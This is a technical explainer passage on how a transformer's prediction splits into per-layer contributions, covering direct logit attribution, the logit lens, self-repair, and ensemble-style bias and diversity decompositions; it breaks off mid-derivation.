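# Layer contributions to a transformer's prediction: bias, diversity and change across depth

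## How a transformer adds up its layers' outputs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It passes text through a stack of layers and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Each layer adds its output to a running total, rather than replacing the previous layer's output as in a plain neural network, so the final scores split into a sum with one term per layer. Researchers use this sum to study what each layer contributed to a prediction. It is less clear how well the sum measures those contributions, because later layers compute their outputs from what earlier layers added.

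### One token's path through the network

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The token to track is the last one, "is", because the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position.

The model first looks up "is" in its embedding matrix, which holds one vector of d numbers for each vocabulary item. d ranges from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later step adds something. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made the term popular, but *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) credits the view itself to a 2020 post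 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. At this point the vector contains no information about France, because the embedding of "is" is the same in every sentence.

An attention module is the first to change the vector. Before the vector enters the module, the model normalises a copy of it and leaves the original unchanged, an arrangement called the pre-norm architecture. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Leaving the learned factors aside, the vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5 and becomes (0.2, 1.4). The vector (10, 70) also becomes (0.2, 1.4), so the module receives the vector's direction but not its length. An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries first.

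An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current vector with the vectors at the current and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to mix the vectors after passing them through learned matrices. For "is", one head might put most of its weight on "France". The model sums the heads' outputs into one vector of length d and adds it to the stream. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions.

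An MLP module (multi-layer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward network) then processes each position separately. It takes a normalised copy of the stream, multiplies it by a matrix that typically makes it four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to return the result to length d. The model adds this output to the stream as well. Many recent models replace the MLP with a mixture-of-experts module, which sends each token through only a few of many such networks. The model adds that module's output to the stream in the same way.

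An attention module and an MLP module together make a block, and the model runs through its blocks in order, each with its own weights. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. GPT-2 and some other models reuse the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, as the output matrix.

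Finally, softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A token with a higher logit always gets a higher probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged.

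### Why the sum is exact

Write $e$ for the embedding, $h_l$ for the value of the stream after block $l$ (its hidden state), and $a_l$ and $m_l$ for the outputs of the attention and MLP modules in that block. At a given position,

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l)), \qquad h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l .$$

(The notation leaves out the earlier positions, which the attention module also takes as input.) The stream starts at $h_0 = e$. After one block it equals $e + a_1 + m_1$, after two blocks $e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$, and after all $L$ blocks

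$$h_L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

The sum is exact even though the modules are nonlinear, because the nonlinear computation happens inside each module, before its output is added.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived this sum for image-recognition networks in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* and gave two conditions for it. The path around each module (the residual connection) has to carry the vector through unchanged, and nothing may act on the total after the addition. Without residual connections, and ignoring the nonlinear functions, the output would be a product of matrices, in which no layer has its own term. If the residual connections multiply the vector by a factor other than one, the output is still a sum, but its terms are weighted unequally. With a factor of one half, for example, a module's output shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size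 after ten more additions.

The researchers' motive was training, not interpretation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a 110-layer network with clean residual connections misclassified 6.61% of the test images. Halving both the connection and the layers' outputs raised the error to 12.35%, and halving only the connection made training fail. Engineers kept the path clear because deep networks train better that way, so the simple sum of layer outputs is something of a by-product.

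The original 2017 transformer broke the second condition because it normalised the stream itself after every addition, an arrangement called post-norm. In a post-norm model with 32 blocks, the embedding goes through 64 normalisations before the output, each dividing by a number that depends on everything in the stream at that point. Post-norm models also need a delicate training schedule, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). The field has since moved to pre-norm, which *Transforming Rank* (2026) treats as today's canonical design. Some models, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalise a module's output as well as its input. The stream in these models is still a sum, because the normalisation happens before the addition, and the term each module adds is its normalised output.

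Although the formula weights all module outputs equally, they do not necessarily contribute equally to the result. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) points out that a pre-norm stream grows roughly in proportion to depth, which dilutes each module's contribution, and that later modules learn larger outputs to keep their influence. The paper replaces the fixed sum with a weighted average of all earlier outputs, computed anew before each module and before the output matrix, with weights that depend on the token. The team trained a 48-billion-parameter model using a more efficient variant that groups the outputs, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger model that uses the same variant. In such models, the final vector can still be broken down into module outputs, but their weights change from token to token and there is no single running total to follow. Analyses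 that rely on the plain sum used in standard pre-norm transformers therefore do not apply unchanged to every new model.

Even in the standard case, the sum above doesn't extend directly to the logits, because the final hidden state first goes through the last normalisation, which divides it by a number computed from all the terms together. Once the model has run and that number is known, we can hold it fixed and split the logits into one contribution per module too.

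### Blocks, modules and the number 65

Papers use the word "layer" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues say GPT-3 has 96 layers, meaning 96 blocks. In *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count each attention, MLP or embedding component as a layer. By their count, a model with 32 blocks has 65 layers, made up of 32 attention modules, 32 MLP modules and the embedding, and GPT-3 would have 193. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gets the same total by counting 2L "sub-layers" that add to the stream, plus the embedding as a first term. In work on attention residuals, "block" can also mean a group of modules that share one weight. In the AliceAI model, such a group has eight modules and so spans four ordinary blocks.

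Here, a module is a single component, a block is one attention module plus one MLP module, and "layer" loosely means a stage of depth.

The count matters because several of the later measures are averages over the terms of the sum. In an average over 65 terms, the embedding has a weight of 1/65, the attention modules together have almost half the weight, and so do the MLP modules. One could instead add each block's two outputs first and average over 33 terms, or split the modules further, since an attention module's output is a sum over its heads and an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives these finer sums in full. The choice of unit doesn't affect the total, but it changes the average term and the spread of the terms around it, so a claim about how much "the layers" differ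 applies to the unit chosen.

### The comparison with an ensemble

A sum of many outputs, all of them scores over the same vocabulary, looks a lot like an ensemble. An ensemble is a set of predictors whose outputs one averages to get a single prediction. In the version that *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) teaches, one trains N models separately, for instance from different random starting weights, and takes the mean of the probabilities they give to each possible next word:

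$$P(\text{word}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(\text{word}).$$

Ensembling works because different models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three models complete "The capital of France is". Each gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, but the first gives 0.5 to "Lyon", the second 0.5 to "Nice" and the third 0.5 to "Lille", with the remaining 0.1 scattered over other words. Each model alone is wrong, but in the average "Paris" still has 0.4 while each rival drops to around 0.17, so the ensemble is right. If all three had preferred "Lyon", averaging would not have helped. This is why people who build ensembles care about how much the models disagree as well as how good each one is, and why it is tempting to ask the same two things about a transformer's layers.

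Kamigaito and colleagues make the step from sum to average explicit. Dividing all the logits by the number of terms doesn't change which logit is highest, so a model that always outputs its top-scoring token would choose the same token from the average of its module contributions as from their sum. The average does change the probabilities, which a transformer computes from the sum. Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example by 65 lowers the probability of "Paris" after softmax from 67 per cent to 34, barely above the 33 per cent for each of the other two tokens.

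A deeper difference is that an ensemble computes its terms independently. *Unfolding and Shrinking Neural Machine Translation Ensembles* (2017) describes running a separate forward pass through each network and combining the results only at the end. In a transformer, every module after the first takes as input a stream that already contains the earlier modules' outputs.

The comparison to an ensemble holds up well for transformers with one layer of attention heads and no MLP, because every head works from the embeddings and none takes another's output as input. Elhage and colleagues described these models as an ensemble of a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, and several "skip-trigram" models, which also use one earlier token.

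A second layer is enough to spoil it. Ferrando and colleagues go through a stripped-down case in which each layer does nothing but multiply by a matrix. With the embedding $x$ as a row vector, layer 1 adds $xW_1$ to the stream. Layer 2 then works on $x + xW_1$, and adds

$$(x + xW_1)W_2 = xW_2 + xW_1W_2 .$$

The last piece exists only because of layer 1, but the sum counts it as part of layer 2's term. Removing layer 1 therefore also changes layer 2's term. In a real model, with dozens of blocks and nonlinear modules, we cannot separate the pieces this neatly.

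Some modules may undo what others have done. Elhage and colleagues report tentative evidence that certain attention heads and MLP neurons erase parts of the residual stream by adding the negative of what is already there. If so, two large terms in the sum can cancel, and neither makes much sense as a prediction by itself. In an ensemble, one member's error can offset another's only by chance, because each member computes its output without access to the others'. Still, researchers have compared residual networks to ensembles for years, based on what happens when a layer is removed, so the comparison is worth testing before rejecting it.

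Research on this sum addresses three questions. The first is which layers drive the prediction. One can measure the size and direction of each term as it reaches the logits, or remove a layer and see how the prediction changes. The two-layer example gives a reason to expect that these methods will sometimes disagree. The second question is how different the layers are from one another. Kamigaito and colleagues use the ensemble comparison to split the prediction error into one part for how far the terms lie from the target and another for how widely they scatter around their own average. The third question is where in the network the representation changes most. It concerns the running total more than the terms, and one can study it by comparing $h_l$ with $h_{l-1}$ block by block. A block can change the stream a great deal in directions to which the output matrix gives almost no weight, so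 finding the largest change is not enough to identify which layer made "Paris" the prediction.

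## What one layer contributes to the prediction

A module's contribution is the part of the logits that comes from its output. To find it, one passes that output alone through the final normalisation and the output matrix, keeping the normalisation's divisor fixed at its value from the full model's run.

Write $z_i$ for the output of module $i$ at the last token position, $\gamma$ for the learned factors of the final normalisation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the output matrix. In a model with RMSNorm, the final normalisation multiplies the stream, entry by entry, by a scale $s$. Applying the same scale to each module's output gives

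$$s = \frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_L)}, \qquad u_i = W_{\text{out}}(s \odot z_i), \qquad \text{logits} = \sum_i u_i ,$$

where $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Kamigaito and colleagues take this formula from Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*. Interpretability researchers usually call the method direct logit attribution.

Each $u_i$ has one entry per vocabulary item, so it looks like a small set of logits in its own right. Suppose a model has only three modules and is choosing between "Paris" and "Lyon":

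| | Paris | Lyon | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Module 2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Module 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Logits | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Softmax turns the gap of 2.4 into a probability of 92 per cent for "Paris". Module 1 slightly reduces the gap, and modules 2 and 3 together contribute nearly all of it.

Only the last column affects the prediction, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. A module that contributed (5, 5) would have the largest numbers in the table but would not change the prediction. A full vocabulary has no single gap, so researchers often subtract the average logit from every entry instead. In the example, this gives "Paris" a value of 1.2, the sum of −0.1, 0.6 and 0.7.

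### What the frozen scale hides

The sum is exact only for the value of $s$ that the full model produced. Suppose the final stream is (1, 7), the sum of one module's (−2, 3) and another's (3, 4), and there are no learned factors. The root mean square is 5, and dividing each part by 5 gives (−0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which add up to the correct (0.2, 1.4). But if the second module had been absent, the model would have divided (−2, 3) by its own root mean square of about 2.5, giving (−0.8, 1.2), about twice as large. So the first module's contribution is its share of what the full model computed, which can differ from what the model would have computed from that module alone.

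Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for the difference this makes when one removes or replaces the output of a module that no later module reads. If $S$ is the normalisation's divisor before the change and $S'$ the divisor after it, a token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta u ,$$

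where $\Delta u$ is the change in the module's contribution at the old scale. Removing module 3 from the example takes 1.5 off the logit for "Paris" if the scale stays frozen. Suppose the stream also gets shorter, so that $S/S'$ is 1.25. Then the remaining contributions grow by a quarter, the logit for "Paris" ends at 1.5 rather than 1.2, and the loss is 1.2 rather than 1.5.

One way to measure this discrepancy in a real model is to remove the normalisation. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this for GPT-2 Small, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the whole GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the varying divisor of each LayerNorm with a fixed average and then trained the model a little further. Removing all the normalisations at once broke the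 model, so they removed them one at a time and let the loss settle in between. They also added a penalty that kept the length of the stream similar across token positions.

The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection, their cross-entropy loss was between 0.03 and 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. For GPT-2 XL, the loss was 2.40, compared with 2.37. On the unfiltered collection, however, the largest model's average loss rose to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences, while its median loss barely changed.

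Baroni and colleagues used these models to compare two measures of each attention head's effect on the logit of the correct token in GPT-2 Small, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The first was the head's frozen-scale contribution to that logit. The second was the drop in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalised the result again. In the original model, the two measures differed on average by 49 per cent of the size of the drop, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent. In the model without LayerNorm, they were necessarily identical.

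The 49 per cent measures the distance between two reasonable definitions of a head's contribution, so it doesn't show that half of every contribution is wrong. The frozen terms still add up to the logits, which the recomputed drops generally don't. The figure is large partly because a single head contributes little. A change of 2 per cent in the scale moves a logit of 15 by 0.3, which can be as much as the head supplied. The experiment also scored single logits. When the score is the gap between two tokens' logits, the rescaling acts only on that gap, which is often much smaller than the logits, so the discrepancy may well be smaller too. The measurement covers only the heads of one small model from 2019. Freezing the scale is still likely to affect any ranking of heads that depends on small differences in their contributions.

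Some neurons act almost entirely by changing LayerNorm's divisor, an effect that freezing hides. GPT-2's "confidence neurons", in the last MLP module, have large output weights and push all logits by about the same amount, so their direct contribution to any gap is close to zero. But they lengthen the stream, which raises the divisor and shrinks every other contribution. If such a neuron doubled the divisor in the three-module example, the gap would fall from 2.4 to 1.2 and the probability of "Paris" from 92 to 77 per cent, but the table's last column wouldn't show the neuron's effect. Baroni and colleagues tested three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium by fixing each at its average activation. This raised the loss in the original model but didn't change it in the model without LayerNorm. They also found that the models without LayerNorm were more confident overall, but suspect that losing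 these neurons' effect explains only part of that.

### The contribution and the logit lens

A popular technique that looks much the same as direct logit attribution is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to the hidden state after some block $l$, as if the network ended there:

$$\text{lens}_l = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l).$$

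The lens takes the running total as input, so its reading after module 2 in the example also includes module 1. At the final scale, the totals for "Paris" and "Lyon" after each module are (0.2, 0.4), (1.2, 0.2) and (2.7, 0.3). "Lyon" has the higher total after the first module, and "Paris" does from the second onwards. We can use the lens to find when the answer appears and the contributions to find which module's output moved the total.

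The lens normalises each hidden state by that state's own length, so successive readings are on different scales, and a layer's contribution can't be recovered just by subtracting the reading before it from the reading after it. The example avoids this problem only because it uses the final scale throughout.

The lens also assumes that intermediate states use the same directions for tokens as the final state. Belrose and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which decodes the hidden state with an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) learned separately for each depth, to get closer to the model's true output (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, *The Hydra Effect*, 2023). A good prediction from the tuned lens therefore means that the hidden state holds enough information to guess the model's answer, but the trained map, which is not part of the model, does some of the translation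 into logits. Neither lens measures how much a module contributes to the final logits.

### Direct and total effects

The contribution also leaves out a module's effects through later modules. McGrath and colleagues use terms from causal inference to make this distinction. A module's total effect is the change in the logit after replacing the module's output and letting all later modules recompute. Its direct effect is the change after making the same replacement but holding every other module's output at its original value. If the replacement is zeros and the final scale is held fixed, the direct effect is the negative of the contribution. The indirect effect is the change when the module keeps its original output but later modules behave as if that output had been replaced.

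Suppose we remove module 2 from the example. The direct effect on the gap is −1.2, which leaves 1.2. If module 3 depends on module 2's output, its own contribution might fall from 1.4 to 0.4, shrinking the gap to 0.2 for a total effect of −2.2. If module 3 instead compensates for the removal, its contribution might rise to 2.2, leaving a gap of 2.0 and a total effect of only −0.4. The table of contributions is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

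Some modules have no direct effect on the prediction. In "The capital of France is", the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position. An MLP's output at "France" can reach that position only through a later attention head, so its direct effect is zero, even if that MLP is where the model retrieves the capital.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed output. Zeros are the simplest choice, but they can change the length of the stream considerably and put the model in a state that no text would produce, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding them. Other options are the module's average output or its output on some unrelated text, which is called resample ablation. Many depth experiments remove or swap whole blocks, which measures total effects and raises the same issue on a larger scale.

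Removing LayerNorm doesn't make total effects easy to predict either. Baroni and colleagues tried attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in a hidden state from another prompt. The estimates were no better in the model without LayerNorm, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. This suggests that the errors come from nonlinear steps inside the attention and MLP modules.

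### Later modules compensate for a missing one

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, a module's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a module takes away its contribution and may break later modules too. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP module, they measured the direct effect on the model's top token, then replaced the module's output with outputs from 15 other prompts and recorded how the later modules' direct effects changed.

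"The Hydra Effect" reports that knocking out an attention module with a strong contribution often caused a later attention module to increase its own. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. At the middle depths, where compensation was strongest, the later modules together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a module that contributed 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3. The compensation was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, it explained 92 per cent of the variation in how the later direct effects changed.

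It is unclear why a network does this. Earlier researchers saw the same behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random and so favours networks that have backups. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads, since removing an entire attention module is a drastic change. They tested most of their models on a million tokens of ordinary text, which is broader than a set of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models from several families and sizes, mostly in the later layers.

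The results for individual tokens were much less regular than the averages suggest. For some heads with sizeable contributions, the contribution had no clear relation to the drop in the logit. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely. Contributions therefore can't be converted into total effects by applying a fixed correction.

Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from later modules. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP modules of a block run in parallel, so no later module takes the output of a last-block head as input. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for these heads, which only the final normalisation could have caused. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and the normalisation then enlarges what remains. For one such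 head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most, this happened on 91 per cent of tokens when its output was replaced with resampled outputs and on every token when it was replaced with zeros. Across models, the effect of this rescaling came to roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda offer the figure only as an indication because it depends on capping extreme values.

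The Hydra effect doesn't reduce to a change of scale, because McGrath and colleagues held the normalisation fixed when they computed direct effects and still saw specific later modules change what they wrote. But comparing only a contribution and the drop after its removal mixes changes of scale with changes in later modules, and only the changes in later modules are evidence of how the network divides up its work.

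### Modules that erase earlier outputs

Compensation can also come from a later module that stops subtracting. In a simple case from Rushing and Nanda, an early module adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads this and adds $-0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If we remove the early module, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though the early module's direct effect was $x$. In the removal experiment this looks like a repair of $0.7x$, although no module has replaced the missing contribution.

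McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern in the late MLP modules of the Chinchilla model. These modules tended to lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention module that had raised it. Attention modules did most of the compensating when the removed layer was early, but by layer 23 the late MLPs did nearly all of it. A few neurons within the MLPs can do a large part of this compensating. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the single most active of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens where that head mattered most. The neuron that does this varies from prompt to prompt.

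*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed case, following one head in the first block of a small four-block transformer. It measures how much of the head's output $b$ remains in a later stream $a$ with the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 if $b$ is fully present and 0 if it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 through the first two blocks and dropped to 0.12 after the attention module of the third. Six of the eight heads in that module wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 per cent of the first head's output. With the first head's output hidden from these six, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so they were reacting to that output.

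They then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would overstate this head's role in the prediction. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to the attribution, the head favours "bottom" over "top". But the head's contribution stayed much the same when they ran the model on 300 unrelated texts instead, whereas the contributions of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply. The head favours "bottom" whatever the prompt is, and later heads cancel most of this effect.

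The sum is correct here because it includes both the first head's large positive term and the erasers' negative terms, which offset each other. But it is a mistake to read one of these terms as a separate prediction of the answer. Any statistic that treats the terms this way has the same problem, including the split into bias and diversity, where a pair of cancelling terms looks like two layers that disagree strongly. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so their result proves that the problem exists but doesn't show how common it is. They advise checking whether a contribution changes with the prompt, and measuring total effects as well.

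### Single components that beat the full model

Despite these problems, the individual terms can carry a surprising amount of information about the right answer. Chang and colleagues treated each attention head and each MLP as a classifier of its own. They gave four language models eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive (SST2) or what a news story is about (AGNews), with three or four solved examples in the prompt. For each component they computed the contribution $u_i$ and took the label word with the highest entry as its prediction. Each task had 2,000 test questions and 15 prompts, built from five sets of examples and three templates. The averages over the eight tasks, in per cent correct, were:

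| Model | Full model | Best component | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2 | 66.6 | 24.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 76.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 77.0 | 16.0 |

Guessing at random would score 41.7. On SST2, the best component of Llama-2-7B reached 91.7 per cent, against 75.8 for the whole model.

Chang and colleagues picked the best and worst components on the same test questions they report, which inflates the best one's score. The best component of an untrained copy of Llama-2-7B scored 55.2 per cent on SST2, where chance is 50, which suggests an inflation of roughly 5 points. The gain of 16 points in the trained model is far larger than that, but the average gains of 1.7 and 0.7 points in the two stronger models are smaller, and in Llama-3-8B the full model beat the best component on half the tasks.

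A fairer test is to choose the component on one dataset and use it on another. In Llama-2-7B, the component that did best on film reviews classified Yelp reviews with 94.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.7 per cent for the full model. In Mistral and Llama-3, the full model was more accurate by one or two percentage points. So the weaker models do contain single components that solve a task better than the full model, but in the stronger ones the two mostly perform about equally well.

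A single component may do better than the full model because others are biased towards one label. Between 23 and 30 per cent of the other components, depending on the model, predicted the same label for every test question. Suppose one component is always right, adding 1 to the gap between "positive" and "negative" for good reviews and subtracting 1 for bad ones, while the label-biased components together subtract 3 every time. The full model would call every review negative and score 50 per cent on a balanced test set.

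A comparison in the paper supports this account. Chang and colleagues used 24 labelled examples to learn a separate weight for each component's contribution, which raised the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B to 69.8 per cent, 6 points more than when they put all 24 examples in the prompt. When they used the same examples only to rescale the final label probabilities, which corrects a general tendency to favour one label, accuracy was 67.7 per cent. Rescaling therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain without using the components' separate contributions.

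The worst components also carry information about the correct answer. One scored 12 per cent on SST2, a two-way task, so it favoured the wrong label much more often than chance would. Three of the five worst heads on that task attended most to the label words in the prompt's examples, and more to the correct label than to the wrong one. The more they attended to "positive", the more they lowered its logit, with correlations between −0.89 and −0.97. This resembles the behaviour of the erasing modules, though it was not found on other tasks.

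A component's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence, however, because it depends only on which label the component favors, not on how strongly. A component that contributes (0.002, 0.001) counts the same as one that contributes (1.5, 0.1). To test whether accurate components matter, Chang and colleagues removed the 50 most accurate, about 5 per cent of the total, from Llama-2-7B and let the remaining components respond to the change. The model's accuracy fell from 70.0 to 26.8 per cent on AGNews, close to chance, and from 75.8 to 53.4 per cent on SST2. Removing the 50 least accurate lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on SST2 and raised it slightly on AGNews. Direct and total effects therefore identify the same group of components as important, even though they differ for individual components because of self-repair.

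The components' accuracies were also more stable than those of the full models. Two nearly identical templates for AGNews gave Llama-2-7B accuracies of 39 and 89 per cent, yet the accuracies of its components under the two templates had a correlation of 0.81. The average correlation fell to 0.34 with randomly chosen templates. One therefore shouldn't expect a ranking of components to carry over to another task or a very different prompt.

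### Which depths carry the direct effect

In the Chinchilla model, removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, while nearly all of the last layers' influence was direct. Much of this follows from the architecture. A late module has few successors that could use its output, so it mainly affects the prediction through the logits directly. An early module has dozens of successors, which can use its output even if that output doesn't point towards any token. Ranking modules by contribution therefore favours late ones, and a low rank for an early module is weak evidence about whether the model depends on it.

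Recent work on images also points to the last layers, for one kind of information. The CLIP model maps pictures and text into a shared space and labels a picture by finding the closest text. Its vision encoder is a transformer whose output splits into one term per module in the same way, with a projection into the shared space in place of the output matrix. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used this split to look for the source of gender bias in a CLIP encoder with 24 blocks of 16 heads each. On 25,416 photographs of people from 42 professions, the model labelled 78 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39 per cent of the male doctors.

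The researchers compared each head's term with text descriptions of genders and of professions, and selected four heads, all in the last three blocks. They then replaced each of these heads' terms with its average over all images. The statistical association between gender and predicted profession, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.42 per cent. Random sets of four heads from the same blocks did not reproduce the effect, so depth alone doesn't explain it. But the change removed only about a twentieth of the measured bias, and the researchers tuned their selection thresholds on the same measure they report. The same procedure gave weaker and less consistent results for age bias, which they take as a sign that information about age is spread over more of the network.

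## Splitting prediction error into average layer error and diversity

A table of contributions shows what each module added to the logits, but not how much of the model's accuracy comes from good individual modules and how much from the way they combine. Kamigaito and colleagues separate the two with an ensemble-style split of the error into bias and diversity. They define bias as the average squared distance of the contributions from the correct scores, and diversity as the average squared distance of the contributions from their own mean. The error equals the bias minus the diversity. Both words have older meanings in statistics and ensemble research that are easy to confuse with these.

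### Error over repeated training sets

Statisticians usually split a model's error by imagining that they train it many times. Suppose the correct answer to a test question is 20, and a learning method predicts 21, 23 or 25 depending on which of three equally likely training sets it receives. The squared errors are 1, 9 and 25, which average 11.67. The mean prediction is 23, and its squared error of 9 is the method's statistical bias. The three predictions lie at squared distances of 4, 0 and 4 from 23, so their variance is 2.67. The bias and the variance add up to the average squared error of 11.67.

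Write $f$ for the prediction, $y$ for the correct answer and $\mathbb{E}_D$ for the average over training sets. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_D[(f-y)^2] = (\mathbb{E}_D[f]-y)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D[(f-\mathbb{E}_D[f])^2].$$

If the answers in the data are noisy, the formula needs a third term for the noise, which no model can remove. Many textbooks call the first term "squared bias". *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) drops the "squared" because the square appears only when the loss is squared error.

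A training method has high statistical bias if its predictions, averaged over many retrainings, miss the target, and high variance if they depend heavily on the training data. A single trained model is not enough to measure either, because it gives only one prediction per question.

### The error of an average

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a similar identity for a group of finished models. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be their predictions and $\bar f$ the mean. We can write each model's distance from the target as its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the target:

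$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(f_i - y)^2 = (f_i - \bar f)^2 + 2(f_i - \bar f)(\bar f - y) + (\bar f - y)^2 .$$

Now average over the models. The last term is the same for all of them, so it stays as it is. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean average to zero. Moving the first term to the other side leaves

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

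The error of the average is the average error minus the spread around the average, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The derivation also works with unequal weights as long as they sum to one, because otherwise the middle term doesn't vanish.

Suppose that the predictions 21, 23 and 25 come from three finished models instead of from one method with three training sets. Their average error is still 11.67 and their spread still 2.67, so the error of their mean is 9. Wood and colleagues point out that the two identities are equivalent. If the random draw in the bias-variance formula picks from a fixed list of finished models, rearranging the terms gives the ambiguity identity. The statistical bias in this example is 9, but Kamigaito and colleagues use "bias" to mean the average error of the models, which is 11.67.

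Since the ambiguity can't be negative, the error of the mean is never larger than the members' average error. It can easily be larger than the best member's error, as it is here, where the first model has an error of only 1. The error of the mean can't be negative either, so the average error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Members that disagree strongly must therefore be far from the target on average, but members that agree may still all be wrong.

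Computing the ambiguity also doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Krogh and Vedelsby used the ambiguity to choose training examples for five networks that were learning a square wave. They picked the input on which the networks disagreed most from 800 random inputs, then added it and its correct answer to the training set. The ensemble learned the function significantly better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

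### Why diversity is not variance

Wood and colleagues join the two identities. For any one draw of the training data, the ensemble's error is the average error of its members minus their ambiguity. They average this over many draws and then split each member's expected error into statistical bias and variance. For squared error and noise-free answers, the result is

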